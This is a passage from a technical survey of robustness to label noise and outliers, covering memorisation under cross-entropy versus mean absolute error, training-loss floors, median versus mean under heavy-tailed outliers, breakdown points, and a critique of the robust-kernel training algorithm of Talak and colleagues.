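Ou and Zhang measured this ratio for networks trained on CIFAR-10 at three rates of uniform noise. With cross-entropy, the average weight on correctly labelled examples was 0.39 to 0.77 times that on mislabelled ones, while with mean absolute error it was 3.2 to 3.6 times. Noise lowered accuracy by 15 to 51 points with cross-entropy and by 2 to 12 with mean absolute error.

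The ratio doesn't fully explain the results. At the highest uniform rate, asymmetric generalised cross-entropy had a ratio of 1.83 and lost 41 points, while a mixture of cross-entropy and mean absolute error had a lower ratio, 1.51, but lost 27. These figures come from the best of five runs, because a bad starting point could ruin a run.

### Correct labels usually come first

The weights help only if the network learns to predict "cat" for the mislabelled photograph before it learns to predict "horse". It usually does, because correctly labelled cats push the network's parameters in a similar direction, whereas wrong labels push them in scattered directions. At a 40% uniform flip rate with ten classes, 60% of cat photographs carry the label "cat" and only 4.4% carry any particular wrong label. Learning from the correctly labelled majority also lowers the probability the network assigns to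 the wrong labels. Ou and Zhang found that the margins of mislabelled examples kept falling under robust losses and kept rising under cross-entropy.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports how clearly the two stages separate in multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers). The table shows the networks' state after five epochs.

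| Share of labels corrupted | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted examples for which the network predicts the correct class | 96.3% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 82.8% |
| Predictions that match the training labels | 79.0% | 59.1% | 39.3% | 20.0% |

At that point the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. Accuracy on clean test data had already peaked between epochs 3 and 6.

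Networks do not always fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes how networks trained with cross-entropy on the full dataset at every step can fit mislabelled examples first, especially when few labels are wrong. It attributes this to the gradient pushing harder on each mislabelled example. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST after one epoch. In full-batch training one epoch is a single update, so this result covers only the very start of training.

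### Learning rates and stopping times

Even under mean absolute error, mislabelled examples can end up with larger weights than correctly labelled ones. Once the network gives a correct label a probability of 0.999, that example's weight falls to 0.001. A mislabelled example with a weight of 0.02 then has about 20 times as much influence. Ou and Zhang argue that if training continues, the mislabelled examples eventually dominate the gradient.

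They confirmed this on MNIST with uniform noise. With a constant learning rate and many more epochs than usual, the network trained with mean absolute error eventually overfitted the wrong labels, as one trained with cross-entropy does. This suggests that the networks that Olmin and Lindsten trained from random weights may have been on a nearly flat stretch of the loss surface rather than in true local minima, although the two setups differed.

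Ou and Zhang also made cross-entropy robust on MNIST by changing only its constant learning rate. A lower rate slows learning, so the network does not fit the correctly labelled examples closely enough for their weights to vanish. A higher rate also worked, which they attribute to the regularising effect of larger, noisier steps. Because the loss was cross-entropy throughout, a property of the loss alone cannot explain the difference in robustness.

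The learning rate also matters on harder data. On CIFAR-100, the schedule change that helped α-MAE also helped generalised cross-entropy. Lemire Paquin and colleagues report that its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 58.4% at 60% uniform noise, and from 21.5% to 38.5% at 80%. Cross-entropy gained about 7 percentage points at each noise level.

Most comparisons of losses fix the number of epochs in advance. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that most studies proposing robust losses seem not to use early stopping (ending training when validation accuracy stops improving). Instead, they rely on the loss to limit overfitting until the last epoch. Part of the robust losses' reported advantage over cross-entropy may therefore come from differences in how quickly networks memorise wrong labels, and stopping earlier would reduce that part.

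### A floor under the training loss

Toner and Storkey propose to stop the training loss from falling below the level that a good classifier could reach without memorising. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*, start from the fact that nobody can predict random flips. Even a classifier that knows the correct class and the flip rate has some expected loss on the noisy labels. For cross-entropy this is the entropy of the noisy label. If the correct class of every input is certain and the noise is uniform, the entropy is

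B = −(1 − η) log(1 − η) − η log(η/(K − 1)).

For K = 10 and η = 0.4, the first term is 0.31 and the second is 1.25, so B is about 1.55. A training loss far below 1.55 on a large dataset suggests that the network has fitted the flipped labels.

One training method replaces the average loss on each batch of examples with its distance from a floor, B. While the average is above B, the gradient is unchanged. If the average falls below B, the gradient changes sign, and the update raises the loss again.

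The floor is useful even with forward correction, a popular method that applies the flip probabilities to the network's output before comparing it with the noisy label. At a flip rate of 0.4, the altered output never gives any label a probability above 0.6, so the loss cannot fall below −log 0.6 = 0.51. This is well under 1.55, so the network can still reduce its loss much further by memorising wrong labels.

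The next table shows the accuracies that Toner and Storkey report with and without the floor, in per cent.

| Loss | MNIST, 60% noise | With floor | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | With floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.3 | 93.0 | 59.9 | 76.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 83.8 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Forward-corrected cross-entropy | 92.3 | 92.7 | 75.1 | 82.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 96.4 | – | 78.9 | – |

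Cross-entropy with a floor comes within about three points of mean absolute error on both datasets. Most of the gap between ordinary cross-entropy and mean absolute error was therefore due to overfitting, which changing the stopping rule can largely prevent.

The method requires an estimate of the flip rate, and its formula assumes that the noise is uniform and that the clean classes hardly overlap. If all the wrong labels for a class fall on one other class, the true entropy at η = 0.4 is only 0.67, so a floor of 1.55 stops learning too early. In the paper's tests on two datasets with non-uniform noise, the floor worsened results with cross-entropy but improved them with several other losses.

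A floor does not rule out memorisation either. Suppose a network gives every training label, right or wrong, a probability of 0.212 and each of the other nine classes 0.088. It predicts all 400 wrong labels in the example above, yet its training loss is 1.55. The method works because networks usually learn the correct labels first, so they reach the floor before they have memorised many of the wrong ones.

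Toner and Storkey's analysis applies only to proper losses and losses derived from them, so it does not cover mean absolute error. However, the theorem for symmetric losses implies a similar lower bound. The population risk under noisy labels is never below 2η, so at η = 0.4 an average training loss well below 0.8 indicates memorisation.

### When memorisation does little harm

Networks trained with robust losses can still overfit on current benchmarks. Hu and Ma plot test accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 for generalised cross-entropy and for a combination of normalised cross-entropy with an asymmetric loss. With both, accuracy rises quickly at first, then levels off or declines under several kinds of noise as the network fits wrong labels. They acknowledge that noise tolerance concerns the expected risk and does not rule out overfitting late in training.

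But a network can also memorise wrong labels without losing accuracy on new inputs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 photographs of automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. As the networks memorised the automobiles, the small and shallow ones became less accurate on new cats and dogs. The larger, deeper ones reached their best test accuracy only after they had fitted every random label, and early stopping brought them no visible benefit.

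The automobiles, like the leopards labelled "cat", are easy outliers for a flexible network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with randomly labelled cats and dogs, and also with cross-entropy in place of squared error, and found the same pattern. However, with two classes, labelling 20% of the photographs at random makes only about 10% of the labels wrong, far less than the 40% to 80% noise in most comparisons of losses.

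They also derive a case in which memorising every training label is best. Their model, a kernel method, predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. In high dimensions, the similarity splits into a linear part, which learns the rule shared by all the examples, and a part that fits each training label separately with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. If the second part is too weak relative to the first, the linear part has to fit the random labels too, and early stopping helps. If the second part is stronger, accuracy improves until every label is fitted. At exactly the right balance, the fully trained classifier is more accurate than any other in the family at any stopping time.

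This is a precise version of the memoriser that reproduces 1,000 labels and classifies everything else correctly. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not explain how deep networks reach a similar balance. Their result also concerns squared error and a particular fitting method, so it gives no reason to prefer a symmetric loss.

### How much the theorem explains

The theorem does help describe the beginning of training. For a symmetric loss under uniform noise, the gradient of the noisy population risk is exactly g times the clean gradient. During the first pass through the data, the network has not yet been trained on the next example's label, so its expected update is g times the clean update. With ten classes and 40% noise, g is 0.556, so training proceeds on average as if the labels were clean and the learning rate were a little over half as large, although individual updates are noisier.

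The argument no longer holds from the second pass onwards, because the weights then depend on the labels the network is about to see again. By then, a network trained with cross-entropy has usually learned much the same patterns as one trained with a symmetric loss. The gradients of the two losses are close while the network's scores are still nearly equal, which is consistent with the high accuracy of ordinary networks in the first few epochs.

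Most of the gap between the losses develops over the following hundreds of epochs, and the training dynamics explain it better than the theorem does. Olmin and Lindsten show with pretrained networks that mean absolute error does not penalise memorisation, and Ou and Zhang show experimentally that the same loss can be robust or fragile depending on the learning rate and the length of training.

Ou and Zhang's modified version of mean absolute error is a further test because it separates the weighting from the symmetry. Mean absolute error learns slowly at first with 100 classes, so they stretched its weighting function to give examples a useful weight in an untrained network while still giving little to badly fitted ones. The resulting loss is no longer symmetric when there are more than two classes, so the theorem does not cover it. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, it reached 60.6% accuracy,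 compared with 1.3% for the original, symmetric loss and 39.9% for cross-entropy.

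## Arbitrary outliers and the case of squared error

Every guarantee of noise tolerance so far assumes a particular kind of corruption. Talak and colleagues object that the definition is unrealistic for this reason and that it ignores the size of the training set. Their example is squared error in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

### Squared error under zero-mean outliers

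Let y be the correct number for an input x and f(x) the model's prediction. With probability λ, something adds an error o to y. The error can be very large, but it has a finite variance s², averages to zero for every input, and is unrelated to y once x is known. The expected squared error on an outlier is

E[(y + o − f(x))²] = E[(y − f(x))²] + 2E[o(y − f(x))] + E[o²].

The middle term is zero because o averages to zero whatever x and y are. The last term is s², so the contaminated risk is

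R_λ(f) = R_D(f) + λs².

The outliers add the same amount to the risk of every model, so squared error keeps the same minimiser for any model class, any finite variance and any outlier fraction, even λ = 1. The differences in risk between models also stay the same, whereas uniform label noise shrinks them under a symmetric loss.

Flipping a label from +1 to −1 always adds −2, so label noise in classification does not average to zero. As a result, it shrinks the weights of a linear classifier trained with squared error.

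### Estimating a mean from 100 values

The simplest regression model predicts the same number for every input. Minimising the empirical squared error then gives the average of the training values, and minimising the absolute error gives their median.

Suppose the clean values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around an unknown mean, but 10% of the values are outliers with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1,000. The variance of a single value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000², or about 100,000. The average of 100 values has a hundredth of that variance, so its typical error is √1,000, or about 32, compared with 0.1 without outliers.

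The median depends only on how many values lie on each side of it, so an outlier at 3,000 has no more effect than one at 3. Its typical error in a large sample is 1/(2d√n), where d is the probability density at the centre. Here d is about 0.9 × 0.399 = 0.359, which gives an error of 0.14.

| Number of values | Typical error of the average | Typical error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 0.14 |
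| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.014 |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 0.0004 |

The average needs ten million values to reach an error of 0.1, while the median needs about 200. Squared error is noise-tolerant throughout, but that does not help somebody with only 100 values. More complex models have the same problem. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that least squares can be far from optimal when extreme values are common.

 

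### Outliers without a mean

Some distributions have such heavy tails that they have no mean. The Cauchy distribution is the standard example, and Wen, Betken and Koolen (2025), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Ridge Regression Using the Cauchy Loss Function*, list finance and radar images among the places where it occurs. If the outliers follow a Cauchy distribution, every model has an infinite squared-error risk, so the definition of noise tolerance cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one.

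More data doesn't make the average more accurate either. If 10% of the values are Cauchy outliers with a scale of 1,000, the average is more than about 100 away from the centre half of the time, whether there are a hundred values or ten million. With the same outliers, the median of 100 values has a typical error of 0.14.

Wen and colleagues recommend the Cauchy loss, c² log(1 + r²/c²), where r is the difference between the prediction and the observed value. It resembles squared error for small r but grows only logarithmically for large r. They prove that its risk is finite whenever log(1 + o²) has a finite expectation. If the noise is also symmetric and its density decreases steadily with distance from zero, the true function minimises this risk.

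Absolute error can still work under such noise, although they call it ineffective because its risk is infinite too. For any two predictions a and b, the absolute errors |y − a| and |y − b| never differ by more than |a − b|. The expected difference in absolute error between two models is therefore finite, and comparing models by that difference still leads to the median. This approach fails for squared error because the difference between two squared errors grows with y.

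### Influence and breakdown

Robust statistics, the field that studies such estimates, has two main measures of sensitivity. The first is the influence function, which *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) describes as the effect of an infinitesimal amount of contamination at a given point. For an estimate that minimises a sum of losses, the influence is proportional to the derivative of the loss. The table shows the size of this derivative at three distances from the estimate.

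| Loss | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cauchy loss, c = 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The second is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) notes that it is 1/n for the average of n values and 1/2 for the median. No location estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data can have a breakdown point above 1/2.

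A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays within some limit, which may be far from the true value. If 10% of the values are outliers far above all the others, the example's median shifts by 0.14, however large the sample; with 40%, it shifts by 0.97. Klooster and Nielsen (2025) prove in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* that the median does not approach the true value as the sample grows under such one-sided outliers. An estimate based on Tukey's loss, which is constant beyond a certain distance, does approach it if the outliers are far enough away and the good values form a large enough majority.

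Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, replace "arbitrarily far" with a chosen distance and ask how many values an adversary must change to move an estimate that far. Changing one value is enough to move the average any distance. Their formula implies that changing 10 of 100 values from a standard normal distribution can move the median by about 0.25, and changing 40 can move it by about 1.3. The shift of 0.25 is larger than the 0.14 above because the adversary also removes good values from the other side, as with nasty noise in classification.

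### Bounded labels, unbounded inputs

An input can be extreme, but a wrong class label cannot, because it is one of only K possibilities. In logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with log loss, each example contributes (p − y)x to the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, where y is the label, 0 or 1, and p is the predicted probability of 1. The size of p − y never exceeds 1, but x has no limit. Consistent with this, *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) finds that ordinary maximum likelihood bounds the influence of wrong labels but not that of extreme inputs.

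A single training example can make a classifier much worse. Suppose 100 training inputs are split evenly between x = 1 and x = −1, and on each side 90% of the labels match the sign of x. The classifier gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The w that minimises log loss is about 2.2, and with it the classifier agrees with 90% of the labels.

Adding one example at x = 1,000 with a negative label changes the best w to −0.003. At w = 2.2, that example's loss would be about 2,200, compared with 33 for all the other examples together. Because the new w is negative, the classifier reverses its prediction for every ordinary input and matches only 10% of their labels.

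Chi and Scott (2011), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, call such a collapse of the weights towards zero "implosion". They cite a proof that with p input features, 2p outliers can make the weights arbitrarily small. To remedy this, they minimise the squared difference between y and the predicted probability. The loss on any data point is then at most 1, so the best w in the example stays close to 2.2. Squared error is therefore fragile when the output is unbounded but much less so when the output is a probability.

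Mean absolute error offers the same protection, but training may not benefit from it. Both losses have a second, local minimum just below w = 0. At w = 0, the outlier's gradient is more than ten times as large as the combined gradient of the other 100 examples, so gradient descent that starts there and takes small steps ends in this local minimum. Rescaling or clipping extreme inputs avoids the problem. It rarely occurs with photographs, because their pixel values have fixed limits.

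The ordinary breakdown point misses this failure because the weight never becomes large. Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018) propose a different measure for classifiers in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*. Werner (2021) describes it in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* as the smallest fraction of changed examples that can turn the weight vector by at least 90 degrees.

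Breakdown points also share a weakness with noise tolerance, which is that a useless method can meet the criterion. *Breakdown and groups* points out that in logistic regression, an estimate that is zero for every dataset has a breakdown point of 1. Similarly, the loss that is always zero is noise-tolerant.

### Robust kernels

Talak and colleagues propose a condition on the loss that does not mention the outlier distribution. They start from an ordinary loss r, such as squared error or cross-entropy, and pass it through a function σ(r). They call σ a robust kernel if it meets three conditions:

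- its slope σ′(r) approaches 1 as r approaches 0
- σ′(r) approaches 0 as r grows without limit
- σ″(r) is never positive, so the slope never increases.

Small losses then stay almost unchanged, while further increases in a large loss count for less and less. The definition is meant to cover losses from robotics and computer vision as well as those for noisy labels.

Mean absolute error fits this description. If r is the cross-entropy −log u_y, then 1 − exp(−r) = 1 − u_y. The slope of this kernel is exp(−r) = u_y, and mean absolute error multiplies the gradient of cross-entropy by this slope. The table gives the slopes of several kernels for the two photographs of cats with the output (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and for a label with a probability of one in a million.

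| Kernel applied to cross-entropy | Label "cat", u_y = 0.90 | Label "horse", u_y = 0.02 | u_y = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, 1 − exp(−r) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |
| Truncated, min(r, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geman-McClure, r/(1 + r) | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Cauchy, log(1 + r) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, a = 4 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Talak and colleagues state that all the kernels they list meet the definition, but one of them, symmetric cross-entropy, does not. This loss adds a multiple a of mean absolute error to cross-entropy. Scaled to have a slope of 1 at zero, its kernel is (r + a(1 − exp(−r)))/(1 + a), with slope (1 + a exp(−r))/(1 + a). As r grows, the slope falls only to 1/(1 + a), so with a = 4 even the worst-fitted example keeps a fifth of its influence. Three other kernels, as printed, have a slope other than 1 at zero, but multiplying each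 by a constant corrects this.

The conditions also don't guarantee robustness in the classical sense. Barron's kernel, one of those listed, meets all three conditions when its parameter α is 1.5 and it is scaled correctly. But when applied to squared error, it grows like |r|^1.5, where r is the difference between prediction and observation. The derivative is unbounded, so one bad value among 100 can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

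Robust kernels are also not the same as noise-tolerant losses. Generalised cross-entropy has a robust kernel but is not symmetric. The unhinged loss for two classes is symmetric, but its slope as a function of the cross-entropy r is e^r/(e^r − 1), which falls to 1 as r grows, whereas the slope of a robust kernel falls to 0.

### Training with weights

A robust kernel turns the problem into ordinary training with a weight v on each example. For a strictly concave kernel, Talak and colleagues show that

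σ(r) = the minimum over v between 0 and 1 of v r + Φ(v),

where Φ is a penalty that stops all the weights from falling to zero. The best weight is v = σ′(r). For mean absolute error, Φ(v) = v log v + 1 − v. Setting the derivative r + log v to zero gives v = exp(−r), and substituting this back gives 1 − exp(−r), as required.

This adapts the Black-Rangarajan duality, an older result that rewrites robust estimation as weighted least squares. The adapted version keeps the original loss, so developers can reuse their existing training code. Applying the older version directly to cross-entropy would have produced a weighted sum of squared cross-entropies.

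The resulting Adaptive Alternation Algorithm uses a kernel with an adjustable scale c and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the loss of each example under the current model.
2. Every few rounds, choose c so that the average weight equals a target ζ, which should be roughly the share of good examples.
3. Give each example the weight σ′(r).
4. Take one or more gradient steps on the weighted loss, keeping the weights fixed.

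With the truncated kernel, the second step keeps the share ζ of examples with the lowest losses. In the example with 100 values, suppose ζ = 0.9 and the current estimate is the average, which is wrong by 32. The good values all lie about 32 from this estimate, whereas most outliers lie hundreds away. Keeping the closest 90 values usually removes all ten outliers in the first round, and the average of the rest has a typical error of about 0.1.

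Talak and colleagues say their rule for c avoids complex tuning, but the user still has to choose ζ. At ζ = 0.95, the algorithm in this example would keep about five outliers, leaving a typical error of around 9.

### Gradient noise and convergence

Large networks learn from small batches, so a single outlier can disturb an update even when the outliers' effects average to zero over the whole dataset. Let h be the difference between an outlier's gradient and the gradient its correct version would have given. For batches of one example and outliers whose h average to zero, Talak and colleagues bound the variance of an update by 3λ times the squared step size times the average of ‖h‖² over the outliers. The robust kernel multiplies each ‖h‖² in this bound by the square of that outlier's weight.

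Under the Geman-McClure kernel with c = 1, an outlier 1,000 away from the current estimate has a squared error of a million but a weight of only about 10⁻¹². The weighting can also introduce a bias if the outliers on one side are closer to the estimate than those on the other. The closer outliers receive larger weights, so the gradients from the two sides no longer cancel.

Two theorems then each describe a region of model weights in which training converges to the minimum value of the clean loss. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the average of ‖h‖² must stay below a limit M. For the new algorithm, only the weighted average must stay below M, which allows a larger region. Both theorems assume that the clean losses are smooth, that their gradients are large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, and that h is at least as large as the clean gradient. The second theorem also assumes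 that each clean gradient points in broadly the same direction as the overall one.

Talak and colleagues present these as results for arbitrary outliers, but a small example contradicts the first theorem. Suppose every clean value is 0, 10% of the values are outliers at 100, and the loss is (m − y)², where m is the estimate. Then h always has size 200, and all the assumptions hold between m = 0 and m = 100. But stochastic gradient descent with a small step size settles near m = 10, where the clean loss is 100 instead of 0.

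The proof wrongly drops a negative term that is zero only if the h average to zero. The first theorem therefore holds for zero-mean outliers, which is the assumption that Talak and colleagues criticise. The proof of the second theorem takes the same approach, but the weights differ, so the term may not be zero even for zero-mean outliers. A convergence guarantee for every outlier distribution would in any case contradict the example of the striped animals, in which no algorithm can tell the outliers from the clean data.

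The second proof also assumes that every weight stays above some positive number, so it does not cover the truncated kernel, which gives many examples a weight of zero.

### Three experiments

Talak and colleagues tested the algorithm on linear regression, image classification and scene reconstruction, with outlier fractions from 0% to 90% in the first two. The regression task had 1,000 examples, with ordinary noise drawn from the normal distribution N(0, 0.1) and outliers from N(0, 5). They averaged the results over five runs of 10,000 steps each.

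With plain squared error, gradient descent on the whole dataset reached the clean solution, but stochastic gradient descent with one example per step did not. The truncated and Geman-McClure versions of the new algorithm came closer than stochastic gradient descent did. Because full gradient descent succeeded, 1,000 examples were enough here, and the failure came from noisy updates. Talak and colleagues acknowledge that noise tolerance is a useful notion when the gradient estimates have low variance.

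For classification, they trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs in batches of 128, replacing up to 90% of the labels uniformly at random. All three versions of the algorithm were more accurate than ordinary training with cross-entropy. The other baselines only limited or rescaled the gradients. The experiment doesn't show whether the new algorithm improves on noise-tolerant losses, because it didn't include mean absolute error or generalised cross-entropy. It also used uniform noise, the case in which symmetric losses have their strongest guarantee.

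The third task was to reconstruct a scene from photographs with Nerfacto, a neural network that learns to render a scene from new viewpoints. With 80% of the training pixels corrupted, ordinary training with the Adam optimiser produced no recognisable picture, while the truncated version recovered the scene and still worked well at 90%. This is the most impressive of the three results, although the convergence theorem does not cover the truncated kernel.

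### Bias and variance

The mean-estimation example shows that noise tolerance is not a complete account of robustness. The definition concerns only bias, the error that would remain with unlimited data, and not variance, the error due to the particular sample. Under zero-mean outliers, the average has no bias but a very large variance.

Sometimes the median has the opposite problem. Suppose the good values have a mean of 0, while 9% of all values are at −100 and 1% are at +900, so the outliers still average to zero. The median then converges to −0.11, and more data does not remove this bias. The average has a larger typical error than the median until the sample reaches about 720,000 values, and a smaller one after that. A definition based only on small samples would fail to account for the bias, just as noise tolerance fails to account for the variance.

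Other methods reduce the variance without changing the loss. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) survey such methods in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. One is median-of-means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. With 100 values in 25 blocks of four, ten outliers can affect at most ten blocks, so most blocks contain no outliers. In the original example, the typical error falls from 32 to about 0.19.

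The variance is usually a smaller problem in classification. The outliers in the mean-estimation example multiply the number of values needed by 100,000. For a bounded symmetric loss with ten classes and 80% uniform noise, the finite-sample bound grows by a factor of only 81. The objection is therefore much stronger for regression, or for classifiers with unbounded inputs, than for a typical image dataset with wrong labels.

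The alternative also lacks the explicit noise limit that the definition provides. A symmetric loss tolerates any uniform flip rate below 1 − 1/K, whereas Talak and colleagues write that they found it hard to relate convergence explicitly to the outlier fraction. Other methods do give a limit. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) shows that the scores of a classifier with a parameter μ may become unbounded once the share of outliers exceeds μ.

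Bounded scores still don't imply accurate predictions. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) therefore defines a breakdown number in terms of the risk, as the smallest number of added data points that can make a method miss a chosen level of performance. A method that misses this level on clean data has a breakdown number of zero, so an estimate that ignores the data no longer counts as robust.
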